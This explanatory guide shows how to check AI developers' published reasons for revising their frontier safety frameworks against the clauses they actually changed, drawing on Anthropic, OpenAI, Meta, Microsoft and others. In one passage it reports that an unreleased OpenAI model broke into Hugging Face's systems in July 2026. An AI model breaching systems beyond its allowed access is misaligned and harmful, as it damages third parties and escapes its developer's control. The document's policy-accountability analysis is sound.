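# Checking AI developers' stated reasons for safety policy revisions against the clauses they changed

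## What developers publish when they revise a safety framework

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons or carrying out sabotage itself. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Other developers published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies.

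Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and developers revise them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, assembled the public versions of the twelve frameworks and found that seven developers had issued at least two versions. A new version usually comes with some statement of what changed and why. Many readers will rely on that statement because comparing two long policies is slow. California and the European Union now require some account of a revision. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening.

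### How the parts of a framework fit together

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer will have certain protections in place before going further. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a fairly clear example. The post announcing it, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), outlines how it works.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI evaluates models with automated tests, which it can repeat often, and with slower investigations by experts. It must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a model that reaches High, and must also have them during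 development if the model reaches Critical. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) followed the same pattern through version 2.2. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by presenting the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Models past certain capability thresholds needed stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In practice, these include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

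Version 3.0 reorganized the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that layout. For each threshold, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do as a company and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The company also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has a role in Anthropic's governance.

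The parts of a framework depend on one another, so an edit to any of them can change the outcome for a given model. For example, a developer could keep a sentence promising to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards and still release a model it would earlier have held back. It could raise the threshold, test less often, turn a named safeguard into a general aim, or replace "will" with "may" in a clause the promise depends on. A reader who checks only the promise would miss these changes.

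For this reason, Zhu works with individual commitments rather than whole policies. A commitment is a statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change to a commitment is material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, or the consequence. Renumbering a commitment or rewording it at the same strength is not material.

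### The forms a revision account takes

A revision account is everything the developer publishes about what changed in a revision and why. It excludes news stories and posts by employees in a personal capacity. Zhu sorted nineteen pairs of successive versions by the form of the account. Five had a redline, six had an itemised changelog, four had a narrative, and four had no account.

A redline is a copy of the policy with every deletion and insertion marked. It is the most complete form, because the reader does not depend on the developer's view of which edits deserve a mention. But it gives no reasons for the edits, and readers have to work out for themselves which ones matter. The redline for RSP 3.1 has fifteen marked passages. By Zhu's count, six are editorial, such as changes to the version number and date, and the other nine produce five material changes. For two of those five, Anthropic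 published nothing stating whether the commitment became stronger or weaker.

An itemised changelog helps readers find what changed, but its value depends on how specific the entries are. Zhu quotes two examples. Meta, in its framework of April 2026, recorded that its response to a "high" risk finding had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Anyone can find that clause in both versions and see the direction of the change. Microsoft's changelog of February 2026 has the entry "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations." Microsoft had committed to discussing how to improve the framework every six months, and now commits to doing so at least every twelve. The entry leads readers to the right clause but doesn't tell them whether the discussions became more or less frequent.

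Narrative accounts are prose, typically an announcement post. They are well suited to explaining reasons, and may give readers a good sense of what the company wanted to achieve, but they tend to be organised around the new policy and may say little about the old one. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 post says the company has "streamlined levels to two clear thresholds" and explains both, but does not mention which levels existed before or what followed from reaching them. (OpenAI also appended a changelog of twelve numbered items to the framework, so Zhu classes that revision as itemised.) Anthropic explained the changes in RSP 3.0 almost entirely through a narrative account. Its changelog entry for that version calls it a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to Anthropic (2026), a post about the thinking behind the changes.

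The four revisions published without any account of the changes are all from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026. A reader can still compare the old and new texts to list what changed, if someone has kept the older one, but there are no stated reasons to test.

The forms often overlap, and their contents do not always agree. Alongside the redline for RSP 3.1, Anthropic published a changelog entry inside the policy and a note on its version page. The changelog entry lists three points. The version page note (Anthropic, 2026) describes two updates to the text, plus smaller edits for style and clarity, but omits the third point, which concerns how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. Part of an account can also appear in a separate document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on changes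 to the RSP since the previous report. The first step is therefore to gather all of these documents, since a claim that a developer failed to mention a change may be wrong if the search missed one.

Anthropic has gone further than most in promising an account. Version 3.4 of the RSP commits the company to publish any updated policy on or before its effective date and to record the differences in the changelog. It has no matching promise of a redline, and Anthropic has supplied one for five of its eight revisions. (Zhu's text gives the figure as five of seven, but the study's own list of version pairs has eight.)

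### The versions and their dates

The dates for the RSP are the effective dates that Anthropic gives; those for the Preparedness Framework are publication dates.

| Version | Date | What the developer published about the change |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| RSP 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Changelog with eleven entries; notes on the version page |
| RSP 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Short changelog; note on the version page |
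| RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Redline; changelog entry; note on the version page |
| RSP 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Announcement post; no redline |
| RSP 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redline; changelog entry; note on the version page |
| RSP 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Redline; changelog entry; note on the version page |
| RSP 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redline; changelog entry; note on the version page |
| RSP 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redline; changelog with five entries |
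| Preparedness Framework beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| Preparedness Framework version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Changelog with twelve items; announcement post |

Version 3.4 was the newest RSP in Zhu's September 2026 collection. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July of that year, so readers of the table can check the company's version page for a later one.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No finished successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by December. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new practices, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. These practices may well foreshadow the next framework, but the post contains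 no new clause to compare with an old one. Zhu also lists a Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. It is a companion document, meaning a separate policy or compliance text, and not a third version of the Preparedness Framework.

### Disclosure, explanation and motive

People arguing about a revised framework often conflate three questions: whether the developer disclosed the change, whether the reason it gave explains the change, and whether that reason was the real one. The answers can differ for the same edit, and they depend on different kinds of evidence.

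Disclosure is the easiest to assess. Zhu tests whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that a particular commitment changed and in which direction. The answer can be yes, no, or partly. "Partly" means the account points to the commitment or its class but omits the substance or direction of the change, as with Microsoft's line about its update cadence. Zhu finds that developers' accounts do not fully identify most material changes.

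A stated reason explains an edit if, assuming the reason is true, it would lead a developer to make that edit. Microsoft gave alignment with regulatory obligations as its reason. The line does not name the obligation, but one plausible candidate is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies that sign it to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. That would account for the choice of twelve months but not for loosening the six-month schedule, because a company that holds the discussion twice a year also meets a yearly minimum.

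Developers may disclose a change or explain their thinking without doing both. In its line about high-risk models, Meta discloses exactly what changed but gives no reason. In a long announcement post, a company can give a full and even persuasive account of its thinking without identifying which clauses changed. If the account never identifies a change, the company has given no reason for that change, only a general theme that may or may not apply to it. It therefore makes sense to check whether a developer disclosed a change before assessing its reasons.

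Motive is harder to establish, because comparing texts gives only indirect evidence of why people made a decision. Microsoft may have found twice-yearly discussions burdensome, or lawyers may have made all the dates in the document consistent without giving this one much thought. The two versions would look the same either way. OpenAI's pending rewrite raises the same difficulty. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI has maintained that its tighter safety measures are not solely a response to that breach. When the new framework appears, readers will be able to check which clauses deal with containment and monitoring, but not how much the breach influenced the decision.

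If a stated reason fits few of the edits a developer offers it for, or would equally have called for edits the developer did not make, that is indirect evidence that something else was at work. The strength of that evidence depends on how plausible the innocent explanations are, such as haste, a summary aimed at lay readers, or a changelog written by people who knew only part of the revision. Zhu finds that developers' accounts fail to identify weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones, but does not infer intent, partly because the people who write changelogs may favor the new instruments and so describe those. A good fit doesn't prove that the stated reason was the main one, since a company can have several true reasons for an edit and publish the most presentable. Direct evidence of motive would have to come from internal records or from people who took part in the decision.

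## Collecting the versions and listing every changed clause

Before judging a developer's reasons for a revision, a reader needs a list of what changed that doesn't rely on the developer's own summary. To make one, the reader chooses which texts to compare and then goes through them one commitment at a time. Zhu gives a detailed procedure for both steps, and most of the rules below come from that study. Someone checking a single revision can follow the same steps with two PDF files and a spreadsheet.

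### Fixing the texts

Zhu first worked out which versions exist by checking each developer's framework page and version history, then its announcement posts, then dated captures in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages. Zhu used outsiders' lists to find candidates but never accepted a version on their evidence alone. A gap in the numbering didn't count as proof of a missing version either. For example, Meta's earliest framework in the collection is version 1.1, but that doesn't show that Meta ever published a 1.0. News reports need the same caution. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) is a reason to keep checking OpenAI's site, but it provides no new text to compare.

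Titles can also mislead. Meta called its 2025 document the Frontier AI Framework and the 2026 successor the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so a search for the old title could miss the new version. Microsoft's safety framework and the companion document OpenAI published in May 2026 are both titled Frontier Governance Framework. Language caused a different problem with Naver, a South Korean internet company. Zhu compared an English summary page of its 2024 framework with the full text of the next version, and warns that this over-counts additions because a commitment missing from the summary looks new in the full text.

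The developer's official copy is the best one to quote, but an archive capture is better evidence of what the developer's site offered on a given day, so it makes sense to get both. Third-party copies can serve as a backup. For example, AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, hosts the text of the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for AGORA lists official sources as the origin of the collection's texts. But copying a PDF onto a web page may lose footnotes or formatting, which matter when comparing versions.

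For every file, Zhu kept the original as published, a plain-text extraction, a record of where it came from, and a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character is altered. Recording it lets a reader show later which file they used, and lets others check whether they have the same one. Zhu also confirmed that nine passages that Stelling and colleagues quoted with page numbers matched the stored texts. This check takes little effort and can catch a wrong file.

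A mismatch between two hashes shows only that the files differ somewhere. Exporting the same text to a new PDF may well change the hash, so the next step is to compare the extracted texts. But extraction can introduce errors. In OpenAI's April 2025 file, one claim comes out twice because the PDF contains an overlaid duplicate of it. Microsoft's first file yields "lor" where the page should read "low or". Extraction can also hide an edit. Google DeepMind corrected a hyperlink in its framework in March 2025, and the new target doesn't appear in the extracted text. Readers should therefore check the page itself before recording a difference.

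### Files replaced under the same label

Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had published a changed file at the same address or under the same version label, with no new identifier. Two people can therefore cite "version 1.1" and mean different documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is marked "Version 2. Last updated: 15th April, 2025", but OpenAI replaced the file that June. Zhu took the June file from OpenAI and the April original from the Internet Archive. For Anthropic's RSP 2.1, Zhu got the replacement from Anthropic and the original from the archive, while for RSP 2.0 the original came from Anthropic and the replacement from the archive. So a reader can't assume that the file on a developer's site is the first or the last one issued under that label.

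Most of the replacements changed no commitments. OpenAI's replacement fixed punctuation and removed the duplicated claim. Google DeepMind replaced its file twice, once to correct the spelling of a contributor's surname and once to add a note about the hyperlink. Magic, a company that builds AI coding tools, updated the test scores it had given as background for one of its thresholds but did not change the threshold. xAI deleted one organisation's name from a list of those that had helped identify topics for a filter. That list describes past work and does not commit xAI to anything.

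The exception is Meta. It published version 1.1 in February 2025 and had replaced the file by 28 March. In the sentence that sets the scope of the whole framework, Meta deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or". It appears that a model which merely matched the most capable existing models would no longer fall under the framework, only one that exceeded them. Meta also changed what a finding had to concern before the company would withhold a model, from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Zhu classes both edits as material. (The study's text refers to two material replacements out of nine, but its table places both edits in this one file.)

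Anyone who compared Meta's 2026 framework with the later copy of version 1.1 would miss both edits, because that copy already contains them. It is safest to treat a replacement copy as a separate small revision, comparing the original with the replacement and then the replacement with the next labelled version.

Some of these decisions are close. In the same Meta file, "i.e." became "e.g." before a list that helps define a catastrophic outcome. Zhu codes this change as not material, but someone could reasonably argue that Meta had loosened the definition, because "i.e." introduces a complete list and "e.g." only a few examples. In close cases, a reader should keep both wordings on the list, along with the reason for the decision.

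### Collecting the account and the companion documents

The revision account needs the same care as the policy, because a developer can edit an announcement post or a version page without giving it a new number. Zhu saved each account in a separate file with its source and retrieval date. The account for RSP 3.0 is about 14,000 words long, while Microsoft's account for its 2026 revision is fewer than 300. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it would log future changes both on its version page and in a changelog inside the policy, so a reader has to collect both. The date of the saved copy also matters, because a copy of the version page last updated on 26 May 2026 ends at version 3.3 and, on its own, would wrongly suggest that version 3.4 came without any notice.

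Posts by staff and press interviews go in a separate folder, because they are not part of the revision account. The aim is to find out what the company told the public. An employee speaking personally hasn't committed the company to anything, even if the post is more candid than the official announcement, and few readers of the policy will see it. In an interview, a journalist also chose the questions and the quotations. Including this material could give a company credit for disclosing a change it had never mentioned in its own name, or blame for a reason it had never given.

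Outside comments are still useful for finding edits. After OpenAI's April 2025 revision, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for some purpose). Fortune (2025) quotes him accusing OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but also saying he was happy overall that it had updated the framework. His objection gives a reader a specific clause to look up in both versions, but the reader still needs to check what the clause says and whether OpenAI's changelog covers it.

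The next step is to collect companion documents, because a commitment that has left the framework may have moved to one. Zhu catalogued nine (eight versions of three Anthropic documents, plus OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework) but could retrieve only six. Anthropic's are its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a policy on how staff can report breaches of the RSP, and a Frontier Compliance Framework. Internal and public release dates can differ, so both need checking. Anthropic released the updated reporting policy internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March, so for some weeks staff worked under a text that outsiders couldn't read.

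A companion document can also be too recent to use. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, thirteen months after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, so Zhu did not consult it when deciding what had happened to the commitments in the beta version. A clause in the 2026 document can't show that OpenAI had kept the commitment in April 2025.

The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its online portal by the time Zhu collected the documents. Zhu could therefore compare the February 2026 RSP only with the July compliance text. A matching clause in the July text suggests that a commitment moved there from the RSP, but Anthropic may have added the clause months after removing the original. Zhu records such commitments as moved and notes this timing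 problem.

### Monitors that log edits

A reader who learns of a revision late may find the edits already recorded in the AI Policy Watchtower, which is run by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as a watchdog on AI companies. Zhu describes the Watchtower as a log of edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce. Zhu treats it as the closest earlier effort on this subject, but points out that it has no defined measure of undisclosed change and no test of how reliable its entries are.

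One of the group's finds shows why such a log is useful. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several voluntary commitments from its transparency hub, apparently without giving notice. The commitments, made with the Biden administration in 2023, included pledges to share information about managing AI risks. The hub isn't part of the RSP, so the deletion wouldn't belong on a list of RSP changes. But web pages like this one often have no version number, and an outsider is unlikely to notice a deletion without a saved copy.

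The log is better for finding edits than for estimating how often companies weaken their policies. In its launch post, The Midas Project said it uses public advocacy to push AI companies towards stronger self-governance, and its first campaign called on Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents, to publish a safety policy. Such a group has good reason to look hard for unannounced weakenings and perhaps less reason to record every clause a company tightened. This doesn't make its entries wrong, but a reader should confirm each one against two saved texts, as Zhu did with every outside tracker.

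An automated tracker avoids some of this selection. Open Terms Archive runs one for generative AI providers that checks 56 documents from twelve services twice a day. But it started in November 2025, so it has no record of the older revisions, and it focuses on how providers regulate the use of their products.

### Tracing each commitment

For a small revision, a redline or an ordinary word-by-word comparison will show most of the changes, but it fails when a developer reorders the sections and rephrases nearly every sentence. The software then marks almost all the old text as deleted and almost all the new text as inserted, so a reader can't tell whether a given promise was removed or only moved and reworded.

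Zhu compares commitments and ignores the layout. A sentence counts as a commitment if the developer is its subject (by name, as "we", or through a named internal role) and it either has a verb of commitment, such as "will", "intend" or "may", or states a current practice. Conditional promises count, but sentences that describe the risks, define terms, set out other parties' obligations or report a past test do not. The earlier versions that Zhu traced contain between 17 and 73 commitments each, few enough for one patient reader to work through by hand.

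Each commitment goes into one of nine categories. Six concern evidence about risk: what the developer will evaluate, when it must do so and what result crosses a threshold, how it will test, which outsiders take part, what it will publish, and what it must do after a given result. The other three are governance, security, and other measures to reduce risk. The categories help with the next step, finding each old commitment's counterpart in the new version. Zhu defines the counterpart as the passage that governs the same category and object, wherever it appears and however it is worded. For example, a promise to publish test results can't be the counterpart of a promise about testing for bioweapons capability.

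The reader then assigns every old commitment one of five outcomes. "Retained" means that nothing material changed. "Strengthened" and "weakened" mean that the commitment survives with a material change in that direction. "Removed" means that the reader found no counterpart anywhere. "Relocated" means that the commitment survives only in a companion document or in a part of the framework that merely makes recommendations. Finally, the reader marks as "added" any commitment in the new version that has no predecessor.

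If a commitment becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu marks it as weakened and flags the change as mixed. This rule is simple to apply, but it biases the totals towards weakening, so the list needs to keep the flag. Relocated commitments need to stay separate for a similar reason. Zhu groups them with weakened and removed commitments when reporting the overall direction of change. Moving a commitment into a list of recommendations is nearly always a loss, but moving it into a legal compliance document might make it easier to enforce.

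Each row of Zhu's spreadsheet contains the exact words of both versions, the reason for the decision and a confidence grade. Rows for material changes also include a quotation from the developer's account, or a note that the account contains nothing about the change. Zhu's first pass used a language model and worked from the two policy texts and the account together. It is probably better to finish the list before opening the account, because a reader who already knows which changes the developer mentioned is more likely to stop looking after finding those.

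### Deciding whether a change is material

A reader checks each commitment against the six dimensions of material change to decide whether it was changed or retained. The examples below are real edits from Zhu's study, except the disclosure example, which is invented.

| Dimension | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, capabilities or activities the commitment covers | Meta deleted "match or" from its scope statement |
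| Threshold or trigger | What must happen before the commitment applies | Google DeepMind replaced a baseline of "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates" |
| Actor | Who must act, including any outside party | xAI replaced a commitment to have external testers attack its safeguards |
| Strength | How firmly the developer binds itself | A developer that "will" update its safety case now "may" do so |
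| Disclosure | What the developer reveals, to whom and when | Invented: a public summary becomes a summary for regulators only |
| Consequence | What the developer must do after a given result | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" |

Zhu rejected some simpler tests. Counting every edit would mix changes in obligations with changes in wording. Scoring each version against an outside checklist would measure the policy's overall quality and leave out any commitment the checklist doesn't cover. Looking only at verbs would miss most of the material changes in the study, which concern scope, actor and consequence.

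Zhu sorts verbs into four levels by how strongly they commit the developer. The strongest level contains "must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of practice in the present tense. Next come "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Replacing a verb is a material change only when it moves the commitment to a different level. Zhu treats "we test every model" as equal in strength to "we will test every model" because policy documents conventionally state standing commitments in the present tense.

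The ladder omits "shall" and "plan to", though both are among the words that mark a commitment. "Shall" clearly belongs at the top, and "plan to" probably belongs beside "intend to". The ladder also omits qualifiers such as "where appropriate", although a developer can weaken a promise a good deal by adding one while keeping "will".

Zhu treats the items in a list introduced by "including" as part of the commitment's scope, so dropping one is material. The list may be open to further items, but the commitment still covers those the developer names. Items introduced by "for example", "e.g." or "such as" only illustrate a rule that applies without them, so dropping one is not material.

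The rule for lists is less helpful with a single number. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and later shortened it to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Under the rule, losing "e.g. 2x" would not matter. Zhu codes the edit as a weakening because the threshold lost its numbers, which seems the better reading. The change of baseline alone makes the edit material, and "2x" was the only indication of how much acceleration DeepMind meant.

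### An invented clause pair, step by step

The developer, documents and wording in this example are all invented. Section 4 of the developer's first framework reads:

> Before each external release, we will test the model for dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack and bioweapons capabilities, have an outside evaluator review the results, and publish a summary.

Section 7 of the second version reads:

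> Prior to any external release or company-wide internal use, we will test the model for dangerous capabilities, including bioweapons capabilities. We may have an outside evaluator review the results.

A footnote to the first of these sentences adds: "We do not ordinarily retest models fine-tuned from a model we have already tested."

The reader first establishes the exact text of each version. The copy of version 1 on the developer's site has a different hash from an archive capture made on the day of release. The extracted texts differ only in one corrected spelling, so the reader notes that the file was replaced and moves on. The reader then saves the revision account, which consists of a changelog with the entry "Updated our testing requirements" and a short blog post. The reader also searches for companion documents and finds a Transparency Policy, published on the same day as version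 2, with the sentence "We publish a summary of test results for each external release."

The old clause is a single sentence but contains three commitments: to test, to have an outsider review the results, and to publish a summary. Each could change without the others, so each gets its own row.

| Old commitment | Counterpart | Dimension | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before each external release | Section 7, first sentence and footnote | Scope, in both directions | Weakened, with the mixed flag |
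| Have an outside evaluator review the results | Section 7, second sentence | Strength: "will" to "may" | Weakened |
| Publish a summary | Transparency Policy | None: the wording is equally strong | Relocated |

The testing commitment takes the most thought. "Prior to any" means the same as "before each", and the move from section 4 to section 7 is only renumbering. The new version covers internal use, which strengthens the commitment. But the developer has dropped cyberattack capabilities from a list introduced by "including" and exempted many fine-tuned models in the footnote. Under Zhu's rule, this mix of changes counts as a weakening. If the old clause had read "for example, cyberattack and bioweapons capabilities", the footnote would have been the only weakening.

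The commitment to a summary still stands for now, but it is in the Transparency Policy, which the developer may be able to change by a different process. The reader should save that policy too, because the next revision of the commitment will happen there. The changelog entry goes beside the testing row because it is the only line in the developer's account that relates to that change. The entry identifies the requirement but not whether it was strengthened or weakened.

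### Common errors

The error most likely to produce an unfair accusation is reporting a clause as deleted when the developer has moved or replaced it. Zhu made this mistake in early passes and corrected it on review. Zhu first recorded a commitment on security audits in RSP 2.2 as "removed", then changed it to "relocated" after rechecking Anthropic's compliance document. Naver's 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating AI systems every quarter, and sooner if performance rose sixfold. Zhu at first found no counterpart in the 2026 version, then decided that its assessments before and after launch were a looser counterpart, and changed "removed" to "weakened". Searching for the nouns in a clause helps, since developers tend to change them less than verbs and sentence structure. But a reader who accepts any vaguely similar passage as the counterpart will miss real removals.

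Footnotes can contain whole exemptions, but they are easy to skip, partly because some extraction tools move them to the end of a page or run them into the main text. The wording on fine-tuned models in OpenAI's version 2 is in a footnote, and the main edit in RSP 2.2 was to a footnote about which attackers its security standard covers. Appendices and table captions deserve the same attention.

Readers looking for weakened promises may also mistake new wording for a new obligation. In the replaced file of version 1.1, Meta renamed "internal deployment" as "closed deployment" in a list of release types. The list covers the same types of release as before, though the change looks like an edit to scope on a redline. A simple test is to describe a situation in which the developer would have had to act differently under the old text. If the reader can't think of one, the commitment probably belongs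 under "retained".

Splitting commitments too finely is harder to notice because each row can be correct. In the invented example, someone could give cyberattack testing, bioweapons testing and the testing of fine-tuned models a row each. One weakened commitment would then become two weakened and one strengthened (bioweapons testing, which now covers internal use as well), raising the number of weakenings even though the developer's edits are the same. Splitting can also inflate a count of undisclosed changes. If the developer's account covers a group of edits with one vague line, every extra row under that line adds another change that the developer hasn't specifically identified. Zhu tested for this by counting again with one unit for each section of the policy, which reduced 392 material changes to 170 units and lowered the share that developers had left undisclosed. A reader who reports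 a total should therefore state what counted as one commitment and apply the same rule to both versions.

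## Testing whether a stated reason accounts for an edit

After listing the changed clauses, the reader can look for the developer's reasons in the revision account. To test a reason, the reader can assume that it is true and that the developer had no other, work out which edits would have followed, and compare those with the edits on the list.

### Separating the reasons

A developer's account of a revision mixes reasons with other material. "Quarterly reviews left us too little time to act on the findings" is a reason. "We replaced the quarterly review with an annual one" only describes the edit, and "the new framework is stronger" only praises it. One sentence in an announcement may contain several reasons. For example, a developer might write that it has simplified its testing rules and drawn on last year's releases so that it can concentrate on the most serious risks. These three reasons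 predict different edits, so each needs its own line with the developer's exact words.

The reader then matches each reason to the edits the developer offers it for. This is easy when both are in the same changelog entry. If the developer gives a reason for a class of commitments, the reader has to decide which edits belong to that class. Under Zhu's rule for disclosure, which also works for reasons, naming a class counts only if a reader could use the name to find the affected commitments. "The ASL-3 safeguard requirements" would pass, but "key improvements include refined processes" would not.

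A claim about the whole revision, such as "every change in this version is a clarification", covers even the edits the developer never mentions, so a single substantive change refutes it.

### What administrative law adds

American courts do this kind of checking because federal agencies have to explain changes in policy. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Supreme Court said that courts ask first whether the agency changed its existing policy, then whether it showed awareness of the change and gave good reasons for the new policy. Courts don't review companies' safety frameworks this way, but some of their reasoning is useful for comparing a stated reason with an edit.

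The most useful case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, which work without any action by the occupant. In 1981 it rescinded the whole requirement. Carmakers planned to install automatic belts that people could easily detach, and the agency said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points. The Supreme Court found this explanation insufficient because doubts about detachable belts had no bearing on airbags, which the agency itself had judged effective in 1977. The agency could have kept the rule and required airbags, but it never discussed doing so.

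For any edit, reviewers can ask whether a narrower one would have served the stated reason equally well. If so, the reason accounts only for the narrower edit, and the developer still needs to explain the rest of the change.

A determined critic can always think of a narrower edit, so readers need some restraint in choosing which alternatives to consider. The Court did not require the agency to consider every conceivable alternative. Airbags mattered because the existing rule already allowed them. For a safety framework, the best alternatives are likewise found in the old clause or elsewhere in the developer's policy. A clause in a competitor's framework can also be a suitable alternative. Stelling and colleagues argue that one developer's commitment to a measure is evidence against claims that it is impractical.

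In the same case, the agency had considered nondetachable belts only as part of a group that included the ignition interlock, a device that stops a car from starting until the belts are fastened. It feared that the public would resent the whole group, but the Court objected that the belt, unlike the interlock, did not interfere with driving the car. A reason given for a group of edits may also fit only some of them, so the reader should test each edit separately. The Court also refused to consider reasons that lawyers had supplied after the decision. The test should likewise use only what the developer published with the revision, because a later explanation may be sincere but is written with knowledge of what critics have already found.

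Courts rarely ask whether a stated reason was genuine, but Roberts (2019) did in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, which reviewed the decision to add a citizenship question to the census. The Secretary of Commerce had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. Roberts found "a significant mismatch" between the decision and this reason, partly because the Justice Department had declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. But he had an unusually full record, including more than 12,000 pages of internal material that the government had first left out. He also restated the rule that a court may not reject a stated reason just because the agency might have had others. Justice Samuel Alito, quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, objected that courts had no authority to ask whether the reasons given were the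 Secretary's "only reasons or his real reasons."

A reader with two versions of a policy and a blog post has no such record, so it makes sense to test only whether the stated reason fits the edit. An edit can count as explained even if a commercial motive would explain it just as well.

### What each reason predicts

A developer that cites clarity is claiming that it improved the wording without changing the obligation. If so, the new clause should use more definite words, such as a number in place of "regularly" or a named team in place of "we". A new clause that is vaguer than the old one, or that changes what the developer must do, counts against the stated reason. The narrower edit is usually to define the unclear term and leave the rest of the clause alone. Zhu quotes one claim of this kind, Google DeepMind's announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

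Clarity is harder to judge as a stated reason when the old wording had two plausible readings. The developer then has to choose one, and the choice may look like a weakening to anyone who had assumed the other. Choosing the less demanding reading once means little. But if a developer clarifies eight ambiguous clauses and chooses the less demanding reading every time, clarity doesn't explain that pattern, although it does explain why the developer had to choose.

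If a developer revised a clause to gain flexibility, the reason Anthropic cited in October 2024, it should have changed the method and kept the outcome that the method protected. Suppose a clause requires a particular test to show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The test is the method, and the outcome is that the developer finds out before release. A developer that wanted only flexibility would allow other tests, perhaps on condition that they were at least as sensitive. It would have no reason to drop the pre-release deadline or make testing optional. Readers who write down the protected outcome before looking at the new clause are less likely to describe it so loosely ("keeping risk low") that almost any new clause seems to preserve it.

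Anthropic also cited lessons from experience in that revision. If such lessons account for an edit, the developer should name a problem, and the edit should be roughly limited to fixing it. For example, if an evaluation took longer than the schedule allowed, that would justify lengthening the schedule but not dropping the evaluation. If the developer describes no problem, readers have nothing to compare with the edit. The reason is also less convincing if the developer never had to apply the clause it changed, although it may have learned something from preparing to apply it.

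If a developer revised its framework to focus on severe risks, the reason OpenAI gave in April 2025, it should have a criterion for severity and apply it evenly. The reader can apply that criterion to every risk the old framework covered. Dropping a risk that meets the criterion, or keeping one that fails it, counts against the stated reason. If the developer never stated a criterion, the reader can expect only that something less severe will be dropped, which leaves little to check. The developer could often have focused on severe risks through a smaller edit, such as continuing to monitor a lesser risk without setting thresholds for it. A focus on severe risks also can't explain a weaker clause about a risk the developer still considers severe, such as a cut in bioweapons testing by a company that dropped persuasion to concentrate on bioweapons.

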